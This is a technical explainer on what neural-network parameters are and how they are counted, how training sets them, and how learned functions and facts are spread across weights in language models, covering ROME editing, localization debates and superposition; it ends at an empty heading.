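# What neural-network parameters do, and what a parameter count says about capability

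## What is a parameter, and how are parameters counted?

A parameter is a number in a neural network that is set during training. Language models, the networks that produce text, have anywhere from a few million to more than a trillion parameters, and this total is the most commonly quoted measure of a model's size. Nearly all parameters are weights, which multiply the signals passing through the network; a few are biases, which shift a result up or down. Anyone with the parameters and the fairly short program that combines them can run the model.

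### From a line to a layer

The explainer *Parameters* starts with a simple example from school algebra, the line y = mx + b. Suppose an estate agent uses this line to predict the price of a flat from its floor area. Then x is the area, y is the predicted price, m is the price of each extra square metre, and b is a fixed amount that applies to every flat. Fitting the line means choosing m and b so that the predictions come close to past sale prices. The parameters are the slope m, which is a weight, and the intercept b, which is a bias. Area and price are not parameters, because they differ from flat to flat while m and b stay the same.

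A neuron, the basic unit of a network, extends the line to several inputs. It multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the products, adds a bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For example, if a neuron with this function has weights 0.5 and 1.5 and a bias of 0.2, the inputs 2 and 1 give a sum of 2.7, which is also the output. The inputs 2 and −1 give a sum of −0.3, so the output is 0. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

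A layer consists of many neurons that take the same inputs. Its weights can be arranged in a table, or matrix, with one row per neuron. Running the layer means multiplying this matrix by the list of inputs (a vector). GPT-2 small, a downloadable language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has layers in which 3,072 neurons each take 768 inputs. Each of these layers has 3,072 × 768 = 2,359,296 weights and 3,072 biases.

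### Numbers that are not parameters

Activations, such as the 2.7 and the 0 above, are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

Tokens are the units of text that a language model takes in and predicts. A token is often a word or part of one, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words. TechTarget's *AI parameters* warns against the common mistake of thinking that the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correspond to 175 billion words. Parameters are also different from training examples, which are the stretches of text a developer trains the model on. These texts shape the parameters, but the finished network does not look them up when it runs.

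Unlike parameters, whose values training determines, hyperparameters are settings that people choose, such as the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and how far the parameters move at each training step.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The usual hypothesis is that a network represents a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations, written as a vector. To measure how strongly the pattern is present, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the results. With a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the activations 3 and 1 give 2.6, while 1 and −1 give −0.2. If this were the direction for French, 2.6 would suggest that the text is French and −0.2 would not. Real directions span hundreds or thousands of activations. GPT-3 uses 12,288 numbers to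 represent one word, and Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* explains that these numbers are inscrutable individually and capture relationships between words only when taken together.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It starts with a table of embeddings, which holds one row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. For each token in the text, the network fetches the matching row and adds to it a row from a second table, chosen by the token's position, because word order would otherwise be lost. The result is a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and the length of this vector is called the model's width.

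This vector then passes through 12 layers in turn. (A transformer "layer" is a larger block than the single layer of neurons described above.) In each layer, attention computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and then a feed-forward network does the same. The vector is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the current token's query by the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and converts the results into shares that add up to one. It mixes the values in those proportions, and a fourth matrix maps the mixture back into the running total. In a sentence about a bank that raised its rates, the vector for "its" can take up information from the vector for "bank". Each layer of GPT-2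 small has 12 "heads" that do this in parallel, each with vectors of 64 numbers. The parameters are the entries of the four matrices. Engineers often call the shares "attention weights", but they are activations, because the network computes them afresh for each text.

The feed-forward network processes each token separately. A first matrix maps the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, each neuron applies its nonlinear function, and a second matrix maps the results back to 768 numbers. Normalisation is applied before attention, before the feed-forward network, and once more at the end of the model. It rescales the vector to a standard range, then multiplies each of the 768 entries by a learned scale and adds a learned shift.

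After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. That gives 50,257 scores, which it converts into a probability for each possible next token. GPT-2 uses the same table of embeddings at the start and at the end, so the table's parameters are counted only once.

### How training sets the parameters

Training starts with the parameters set to random numbers, which in GPT-2's case are close to zero. The network processes a batch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. At each position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, and the loss for the batch is the average over all positions. A network that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have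 a loss of ln(50,257), or about 10.8. One that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

The training program then works backwards through the network and calculates, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient. In the simplest version of the method each parameter moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

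new value = old value − step size × gradient

The program then takes the next batch and adjusts all the parameters again. In the standard training runs described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), each batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a little over half a million tokens in total, and the program repeated the step 250,000 times. Nobody assigns a job to a particular parameter. Its final value depends on how the loss responded to it while all the others were changing too. Developers usually train a finished language model further, for example to make it follow instructions, which changes the parameters' values again but normally not their number.

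### Counting GPT-2 small

Counting the parameters requires only the transformer's architecture and four settings: a width of 768, 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a context of 1,024 tokens, which is the longest text the model can process at once.

The bulk sits in the matrices of the 12 layers. Attention has four matrices of 768 × 768, or 4 × width² weights. The feed-forward network is four times as wide in the middle as at its ends, so each of its two matrices holds 4 × width² weights, 8 × width² together. That makes 12 × width² for each layer, or 7,077,888 weights. (The 12 in this formula has nothing to do with GPT-2 small having 12 layers.)

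| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention matrices | 12 layers × 4 × 768² | 28,311,552 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 12 layers × 8 × 768² | 56,623,104 |
| Biases in the layers | 12 layers × 9 × 768 | 82,944 |
| Normalisation | 25 steps × 2 × 768 | 38,400 |
| Output | same table as the token embeddings | 0 |
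| Total | | 124,439,808 |

Biases and normalisation together come to less than a tenth of one per cent, which is why most rules of thumb leave them out.

Khan (2024), in *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2*, checked the sum by loading the published model and having a program add up the sizes of all its tables. The total matched his own calculation from the settings. An online calculator, *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, gives the same figure, 124,439,808, without loading a model, because the count depends only on design choices made before training. GPT-2 small therefore had as many parameters at the start of training, when their values were random and it could not yet predict anything, as it had at the end.

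Some design choices have little or no effect on the total. Six attention heads of 128 numbers would need matrices of the same size as 12 heads of 64, and a longer context would add rows only to the small table of positions. Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters in the layers' matrices, whereas doubling the number of layers only doubles it. For the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the short formula (layers × 12 × width², plus vocabulary × width) gives about 1,555 million parameters, close to the 1,558 million listed on the documentation page *model params*.

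Even so, one network can go by several sizes, depending on who counts:

- 117 million is the figure in early descriptions of GPT-2 small. OpenAI later added a note to the model's code saying that its original counts were wrong.
- 123,653,376 is the total in *scaling laws*, a notebook from the nanoGPT project, a compact reimplementation of GPT-2. It leaves out the position embeddings.
- About 85 million is the size by the definition that Kaplan and colleagues use, which excludes both tables of embeddings, because the relation between size and loss came out cleaner without them.
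- About 163 million is what the same design would hold if it kept a separate table for the output.

The differences shrink as models grow. The embeddings make up almost a third of GPT-2 small, but their parameter count grows in proportion to the model's width, while that of each layer grows with the square of the width. In the full-size GPT-3, embeddings account for under one per cent of the parameters, according to *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters?*, and the rest are split about two to one between the feed-forward networks and attention, as in GPT-2. What a quoted count includes therefore matters for a small model but hardly matters for a large one of this design.

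### From parameters to training compute

The count also gives a quick estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, a guide for people who train such models, splits the 6 into 2 and 4. The 2 is for the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction. For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per weight: one multiplication, and one addition to add the product to a sum.

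The other 4 operations belong to the backward pass, which finds the gradients. For each matrix, the program calculates how the loss depends on the weights, which training will change. It also calculates how the loss depends on the signals that entered the matrix, which is used to find the gradients for the layer before. Each calculation takes two operations, as many as the forward pass, which makes four in total.

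For example, Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, which contains 22.9 billion tokens. By the rule, one training pass of GPT-2 small over this dataset takes 6 × 124 million × 22.9 billion, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their narrower parameter count gives 1.2 × 10¹⁹, because the compute estimate is proportional to the number of parameters counted.

The rule leaves out some computation, mainly the comparison of queries with keys, which grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters. The error is usually small. The notebook *scaling laws* compared the rule with an itemised count for model designs from 74 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the itemised count was at most about 10 per cent higher. The rule also assumes that every parameter is used for every token, but mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token.

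### How published counts grew, and why many stopped appearing

The largest GPT-2 had about 1.6 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Gopher, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, followed with 280 billion, and in 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion. By then, many of the best-known models had no public parameter count. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that parameter counts are no longer disclosed for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored developers on how much they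 reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. They suggest that the major companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. Exact counts are still available for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and count them. For closed models, the published numbers are mostly outside estimates, such as those in the tables of the analyst Thompson (2026). Training compute is also sometimes estimated from outside. When a developer reports no details, the research institute Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores (*Models over 1e25 FLOP*), so these estimates can't be used as evidence that more compute produces better scores.

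## How do many weights together encode one learned function?

The function a network computes depends on how its weights combine, and a single weight rarely means anything alone. This is easiest to see in very small networks, where a reader can work through every number.

### Exclusive or, with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It has two neurons, h1 and h2, and one output:

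h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

Both neurons give each input a weight of 1. The second neuron also has a bias of −1, so its output is zero unless both inputs are on. The output gives the first neuron, h1, a weight of 1 and the second, h2, a weight of −2.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Output if −2 becomes −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
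| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function called "exclusive or". The neuron h1 counts the inputs that are on. When the count reaches two, the weight of −2 on h2 cancels that count.

In the last column, the weight of −2 has become −1, and the network now outputs 1 when at least one input is on. With a weight of 0, it would count the inputs that are on. If instead the weight stayed at −2 and the bias of −1 became 0, the four outputs would be 0, −1, −1 and −2.

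The function still depends on the relation among the weights, so the −2 alone does not store "exclusive or". The −2 cancels the count only because h1 is 2 when h2 is 1. If the weights and bias of h2 were twice as large, the output would need −1 in that position to compute exclusive or. In the original network, −1 in that position gives "at least one".

The network also needs the nonlinear step, max(0, …). Without it, the output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For any such sum, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Exclusive or requires the first total to be 0 and the second to be 2, so no choice of weights would work.

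### Addition on a circle

A person can choose the weights of a network this small. In a larger network, training sets the weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) for a small transformer that had learned modular addition. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. The network has one layer, a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons, which comes to about 227,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

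Remainders behave like the hours on a clock. If each number is a position on a circle, adding two numbers means adding two angles, and full turns drop out. The network uses five such circles at once. On each of them the number a sits at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. These values of k are the network's "key frequencies". The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding table turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa) for each key frequency, and does the same for b.
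2. Attention and the feed-forward neurons multiply these numbers together and combine the products, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, the weights can hold them, and this step is an ordinary weighted sum.
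4. The network adds up the results for the five frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

For 100 + 50 and the correct answer 37, a + b − c is 113. That is a whole number of turns on every circle, so all five cosines are 1 and the total is 5. A wrong answer can come very close on one circle: at k = 14, the answer 45 scores 0.998. Over all five circles, however, 45 gets only about 1.4. (The trained network gives the frequencies somewhat different weights, so its actual scores differ from these.)

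The multiplication in step 2 is the hard part because a weighted sum can't multiply one input by another, so the nonlinear parts of the network approximate the product. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula built from products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. For 44 of them, that frequency is k = 14.

The researchers first looked for this structure in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a series of numbers into waves, to the embedding table and found significant waves at only 6 of 56 possible frequencies. The rest of the network uses five of those six. The weights that lead from the neurons to the answer scores are almost exactly a sum of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies.

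A pattern in the weights could have no effect on the output, so the researchers also tested whether the network used these patterns. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. Removing any one key frequency from the answer scores greatly increased the loss, whereas removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73, or ln(113), that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

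During the first 1,400 passes over the data, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400 it built up the circle method, although its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. That loss dropped suddenly only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded from the weights. The same weights therefore held two different solutions to the problem for thousands of passes. The developers had used weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and the circle method works with smaller weights than memorising does.

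The exact values of the weights matter less than one might expect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) repeated the task with networks whose weights could take only two or three values. These networks tended to learn similar algorithms, though the added noise made the algorithms harder to interpret.

Few learned functions have been explained this completely. The analysis took much manual work on a single task, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on it, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Researchers studying a language model have no known formula to look for.

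### Feed-forward layers as memories

For language models, researchers have mostly asked a narrower question, namely how the weights hold a pattern or a fact. Much of this work concerns the feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each neuron as one memory. The weights that lead into the neuron are its key, and the weights that lead out of it are its value. (These are separate from the keys and values in attention.) The better the incoming vector matches the key, the higher the neuron's activation, and the layer's output is a sum over all its neurons:

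output = activation₁ × value₁ + activation₂ × value₂ + …, plus a bias

This is the same calculation as before, described in different words. To find out whether the "memories" contain anything recognisable, the researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and picked 160 keys at random. For each key, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to texts about television shows. Another responded to texts ending in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or the news media. Because the students saw only the strongest examples, these labels don't cover everything that activates a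 key.

The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each one into a ranking of possible next words, then checked whether the top word was the actual next word in the text that most activated the value's key. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, so the link is real but weak. In the lower ten layers, they almost never matched.

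A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, or hundreds of memories at once. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the word ranked first by the layer was not ranked first by any individual memory. A memory in this sense is a contribution to a sum, rather than a record retrieved on its own. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes this reading as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer.

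### Rewriting one fact

If feed-forward layers hold facts, it should be possible to change a fact by changing their weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

The researchers began with causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls sharply. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the activations at one token and one layer to their values from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activations carried information about the fact.

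Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward layers. The researchers inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as soon as its name is complete, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

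To edit a fact, they treated the second matrix of one feed-forward layer as a memory. This version of the idea differs from the neuron-by-neuron reading of Geva and colleagues. Here the key, k, is the whole list of neuron activations that a subject produces, and the value, v, is the whole vector that the matrix W returns for it. One matrix can serve many such pairs. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers averaged the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random lead-ins, which gave them the key. They then searched for a value that would make the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Finally, they changed the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

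new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The edit has to correct the error v − Wk. The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that occur in ordinary use. Dividing by C keeps the edit's effect on those keys small.

In a small example without C, W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so it maps the key (1, 1) to (3, 7). To change that output to (5, 5), the formula adds (1, 1) to the first row and (−1, −1) to the second, which makes both rows (2, 3). All four weights change, but the new matrix still maps the key (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1), to (−1, −1).

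In GPT-2 XL the matrix has 6,400 × 1,600 weights, or about 10 million. An edit can change all of them, but the changes are closely coordinated. Together they form a rank-one matrix, which is the product of one column of 1,600 numbers and one row of 6,400. This pattern is distinctive enough that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

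The method, called ROME, worked well on a test of 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before any edit. Ordinary training of one layer on the new statement reduced this figure to 40.4 per cent. The edit also affected other text. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

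Each edit works in only one direction, though. Editing a model to link the Space Needle to a new city does not automatically link that city back to the Space Needle, so changing both links takes two edits.

### Does a fact have a location?

Successfully editing a fact at a traced location does not prove that the fact was stored there, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed. The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and many of the facts appeared to sit outside the layers that editing methods normally change. They then edited each fact at nine layers. The editing method ROME scored 99 per cent at its usual layer and above 96 per cent at every other layer they tried except the last.

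The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success. Adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Scores were so high almost everywhere that tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the layer alone explained much less, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

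They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same running total. If so, the places where causal tracing finds information passing through the network need not be the places where an edit can change the answer.

Later work has strengthened the objection. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a single fact, in a model with 7 billion parameters. A standard method had picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness. When the researchers used training to find the best change to those heads' outputs, the model became about as truthful as it did when they trained all its attention output matrices. But the best change at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 randomly chosen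 heads one at a time, and for five of them, changing that head alone was enough.

Tracing results also depend on how the prompt is worded. In the examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing places the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence the model has to complete. These are illustrations rather than a systematic test, but if the fact were stored in one fixed place, rephrasing the sentence should not change the result by as much as eight layers.

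Tracing results are more stable when averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that use the text on both sides of a gap, alongside ordinary models of the same size. Tracing and direct tests of editing both identified the early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who accept that such a region exists on average and dispute only that tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. Editing methods still use averaged tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects seven neighbouring layers for each model it edits, while noting that the weights there do not store facts in isolation.

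Nobody knows where the facts in these studies really are, so there is nothing to check the tracing against. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They randomly picked 1,200 fictitious people from an existing collection of synthetic profiles, with details such as phone numbers and birth cities, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own randomly scattered 5 per cent of the eligible weights, and only those weights could change while the model trained on that group's details. They used models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

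The researchers then applied current "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove information from a trained model. The methods performed well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks designed to recover the details succeeded. Even a simple method erased the details thoroughly when the researchers directed it to the right weights, and the attacks then had much less effect.

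Location therefore matters more for removing a fact than for changing an answer. Hase and colleagues had also found that tracing did not help erase facts, but they judged erasure by the model's answers and had no independent record of where the facts were stored. However, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports an experiment in which accurately identifying the weights that held the planted information did not predict which intervention would work better. The best weights to change depended on the unlearning objective and the type of detail.

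Experiments with planted facts also don't show where ordinary training stores information, and most of the research deals with simple statements that link a subject to an object. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that other kinds of learning may follow a different pattern.

### What "distributed" means

Researchers often say that knowledge in a neural network is distributed. This partly means that one function uses many weights, which need not be close together. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism for this may involve several neurons in several layers. They argue that it is still a single object, one direction in the space of all the network's parameters. This direction is a list of how much each parameter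 contributes to storing the fact.

The same weights also take part in many functions. In the experiment by Boglioni and colleagues, training on personal details such as phone numbers could change only the weights set aside for them, but training on ordinary text still updated all the weights, including the ones set aside. The models kept nearly all their general ability, so the weights that held the phone numbers helped process everything else too. Networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

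A network may use only some of its learned functions on any given text. Braun and colleagues argue that removing the "sky is blue" direction from the parameters should not change the output on a text that has nothing to do with the sky. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found something similar in a small language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into many simple parts and found that a small fraction of these could account for the model's behaviour on any given text. Some of the parts extended over several attention heads, so a mechanism can be spread across heads and still be inactive most of the time.

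Some abilities do depend on particular parts of a network. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling certain attention heads can remove a specific capability. The trained model therefore needs those heads for the capability, but they may not contain all of it. Similarly, removing the −2 from the exclusive-or network would break the function, even though the −2 alone does not encode it.

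## Why does a single weight not stand for a single feature?

Nobody has a list that labels each weight in a language model with one feature, such as French, recipes or sarcasm. Such a list would be long, but there are bigger obstacles. Different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. A weight's effect also depends on the input and the rest of the network. And a trained language model's features rarely line up with individual neurons, so a weight attached to one neuron usually acts on several features at once.

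### Different weights, same function

There are at least two ways to change the weights of the exclusive-or network without changing any of its outputs:

| Version | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, x1 + x2) | max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | first − 2 × second |
| Neurons swapped | max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | max(0, x1 + x2) | −2 × first + second |
| Second neuron rescaled | max(0, x1 + x2) | max(0, 10x1 + 10x2 − 10) | first − 0.2 × second |

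All three versions output 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible inputs. In the last version, the second neuron reaches 10 when both inputs are on, so the output is 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's output, as long as they all apply the same nonlinear function and each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A weight's position in the matrix therefore means nothing by itself. The 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small, for example, can be ordered in 3,072 × 3,071 × … × 1 ways, a number with 9,382 digits.

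Rescaling works in fewer networks because it relies on a property of the function max(0, …), known as ReLU. If the sum is ten times as large, so is the result, and the same holds for any positive factor. A negative factor doesn't work because it changes the sign of the sum. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function called GELU, which turns 1 into 0.84 but 10 into almost exactly 10, so rescaling them this way would change the outputs.

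Attention allows another kind of change. A head scores a token by multiplying a query by a key, so the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 4) give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Now double the first row of the query matrix and halve the first row of the key matrix. The query becomes (4, 1), the key becomes (1.5, 4), and the score is still 10. More generally, one can multiply all queries q by any matrix A that has an inverse, provided that one multiplies all keys k by the inverse of A's transpose:

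new score = (Aq)ᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀk

Queries and keys in GPT-2 small have 64 entries each, so A has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers to choose for each head. Choosing a different A can change every weight in the head's query and key matrices, as well as the biases, without changing the attention scores.

Many newer models, including Meta's Llama models, use rotary position encoding, which leaves less freedom to change the weights without changing the function. It groups the entries of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. If the positions of two tokens rotate the key by 90 degrees relative to the query, the example key (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), and its score with the query (2, 1) is −5. Doubling the query's first entry and halving the key's before the rotation changes the score to −14.5, so this change no longer preserves the function.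 Two kinds of change still do: rotating a pair by the same angle in all queries and keys, or stretching it in the queries and shrinking it by the same factor in the keys. If each pair rotates at its own rate, that leaves two free choices for each of the 32 pairs, or 64 in total instead of 4,096.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make a similar point about word embeddings. If one multiplies all the embeddings by an invertible matrix and the weights that read them by its inverse, the model is identical, yet the individual entries are completely different. (In a transformer, the normalisation steps limit which matrices work.)

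A weight has no meaning of its own if its value can change while the network still computes the same function. Rescaling a neuron in the exclusive-or network changes its weights but not their product along the path from an input to the output, which is −2 whether the weights are 1 and −2 or 10 and −0.2. Likewise, in attention without rotary encoding, the scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product.

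Training favours some of these versions over others. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. The squares of the second neuron's weights and bias add up to 7 in the original network and to 300.04 after rescaling, so training with weight decay would favour the original. The two versions compute the same function, so this preference comes from the penalty. The penalty also does not determine the order of the neurons.

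### A weight's effect depends on the rest of the network

Even in a network whose weights no longer change, a weight has no constant effect. In the exclusive-or network, suppose the weight from x1 to the second neuron, h2, is reduced from 1 to 0.5. If only x1 is on, the neuron's sum falls from 0 to −0.5, but its activation is zero either way and the output stays at 1. If both inputs are on, the activation falls from 1 to 0.5 and the output rises from 0 to 1. The effect of the weight from x1 therefore depends on x2. It also depends on the next layer. If the weight from h2 to the output were +2 instead of −2, the same change would lower the output by 1 when both inputs are on.

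For small changes, the effect is a product of three factors:

change in output ≈ change in weight × activation it multiplies × sensitivity of the output to the neuron's sum

With both inputs on, the example gives −0.5 × 1 × (−2) = 1. The activation and the sensitivity vary with the input, and the sensitivity is zero whenever the neuron is off.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe two cases in which parameters have no effect for a particular input. In one, the neuron stays at zero. In the other, the activations contain nothing that the weights respond to. For example, if a neuron with weights 1 and −1 receives the activations 3 and 3, the products cancel and the sum is 0. In a transformer, a weight's effect also depends on normalisation, because the same contribution to the running total counts for less when the rest of the vector is large.

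A weight whose effect depends on context could still have a meaning. The word "not" has one, although its effect depends on the sentence around it. If a weight had an effect only when the text was French, it would be reasonable to call it a weight for French. Whether such weights exist depends on how the network arranges its features across its neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations, but the network needs to represent three features: the text is in French, the text is a recipe, and the text mentions a dog. It can use three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

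- French: (1, 0)
- recipe: (−0.5, 0.87)
- dog: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their directions add together. To detect a feature, the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, using the feature's direction as the weights, and sets negative results to zero.

| Features present | Activations | French reads | Recipe reads | Dog reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5, cut to 0 | −0.5, cut to 0 |
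| Recipe | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, cut to 0 | 1 | −0.5, cut to 0 |
| French and recipe | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, cut to 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are correct when one feature is present, but when two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that all three features together produce the same activations as none. No method of reading the activations could tell these two cases apart.

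A weight of 2 in the next layer multiplies the first activation. It adds 2 to its neuron's sum if the text is French, and subtracts 1 if the text is a recipe or mentions a dog. Calling it the weight for French would leave out its response to recipes and dogs.

A second weight, on the other activation, can't fully correct this. The three directions add up to (0, 0), so the three features' effects on any weighted sum of the activations also add up to zero. If French changes the sum, at least one of the other features must change it in the opposite direction. The cut at zero hides that change, but only after the weights have been applied.

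This arrangement is an example of superposition. If the two activations belong to neurons, each neuron is "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, code and proper names. Researchers observed polysemantic neurons before the theory of superposition was developed. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in the machine-learning literature to work by Nguyen and colleagues.

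### Why sharing pays when features are rare

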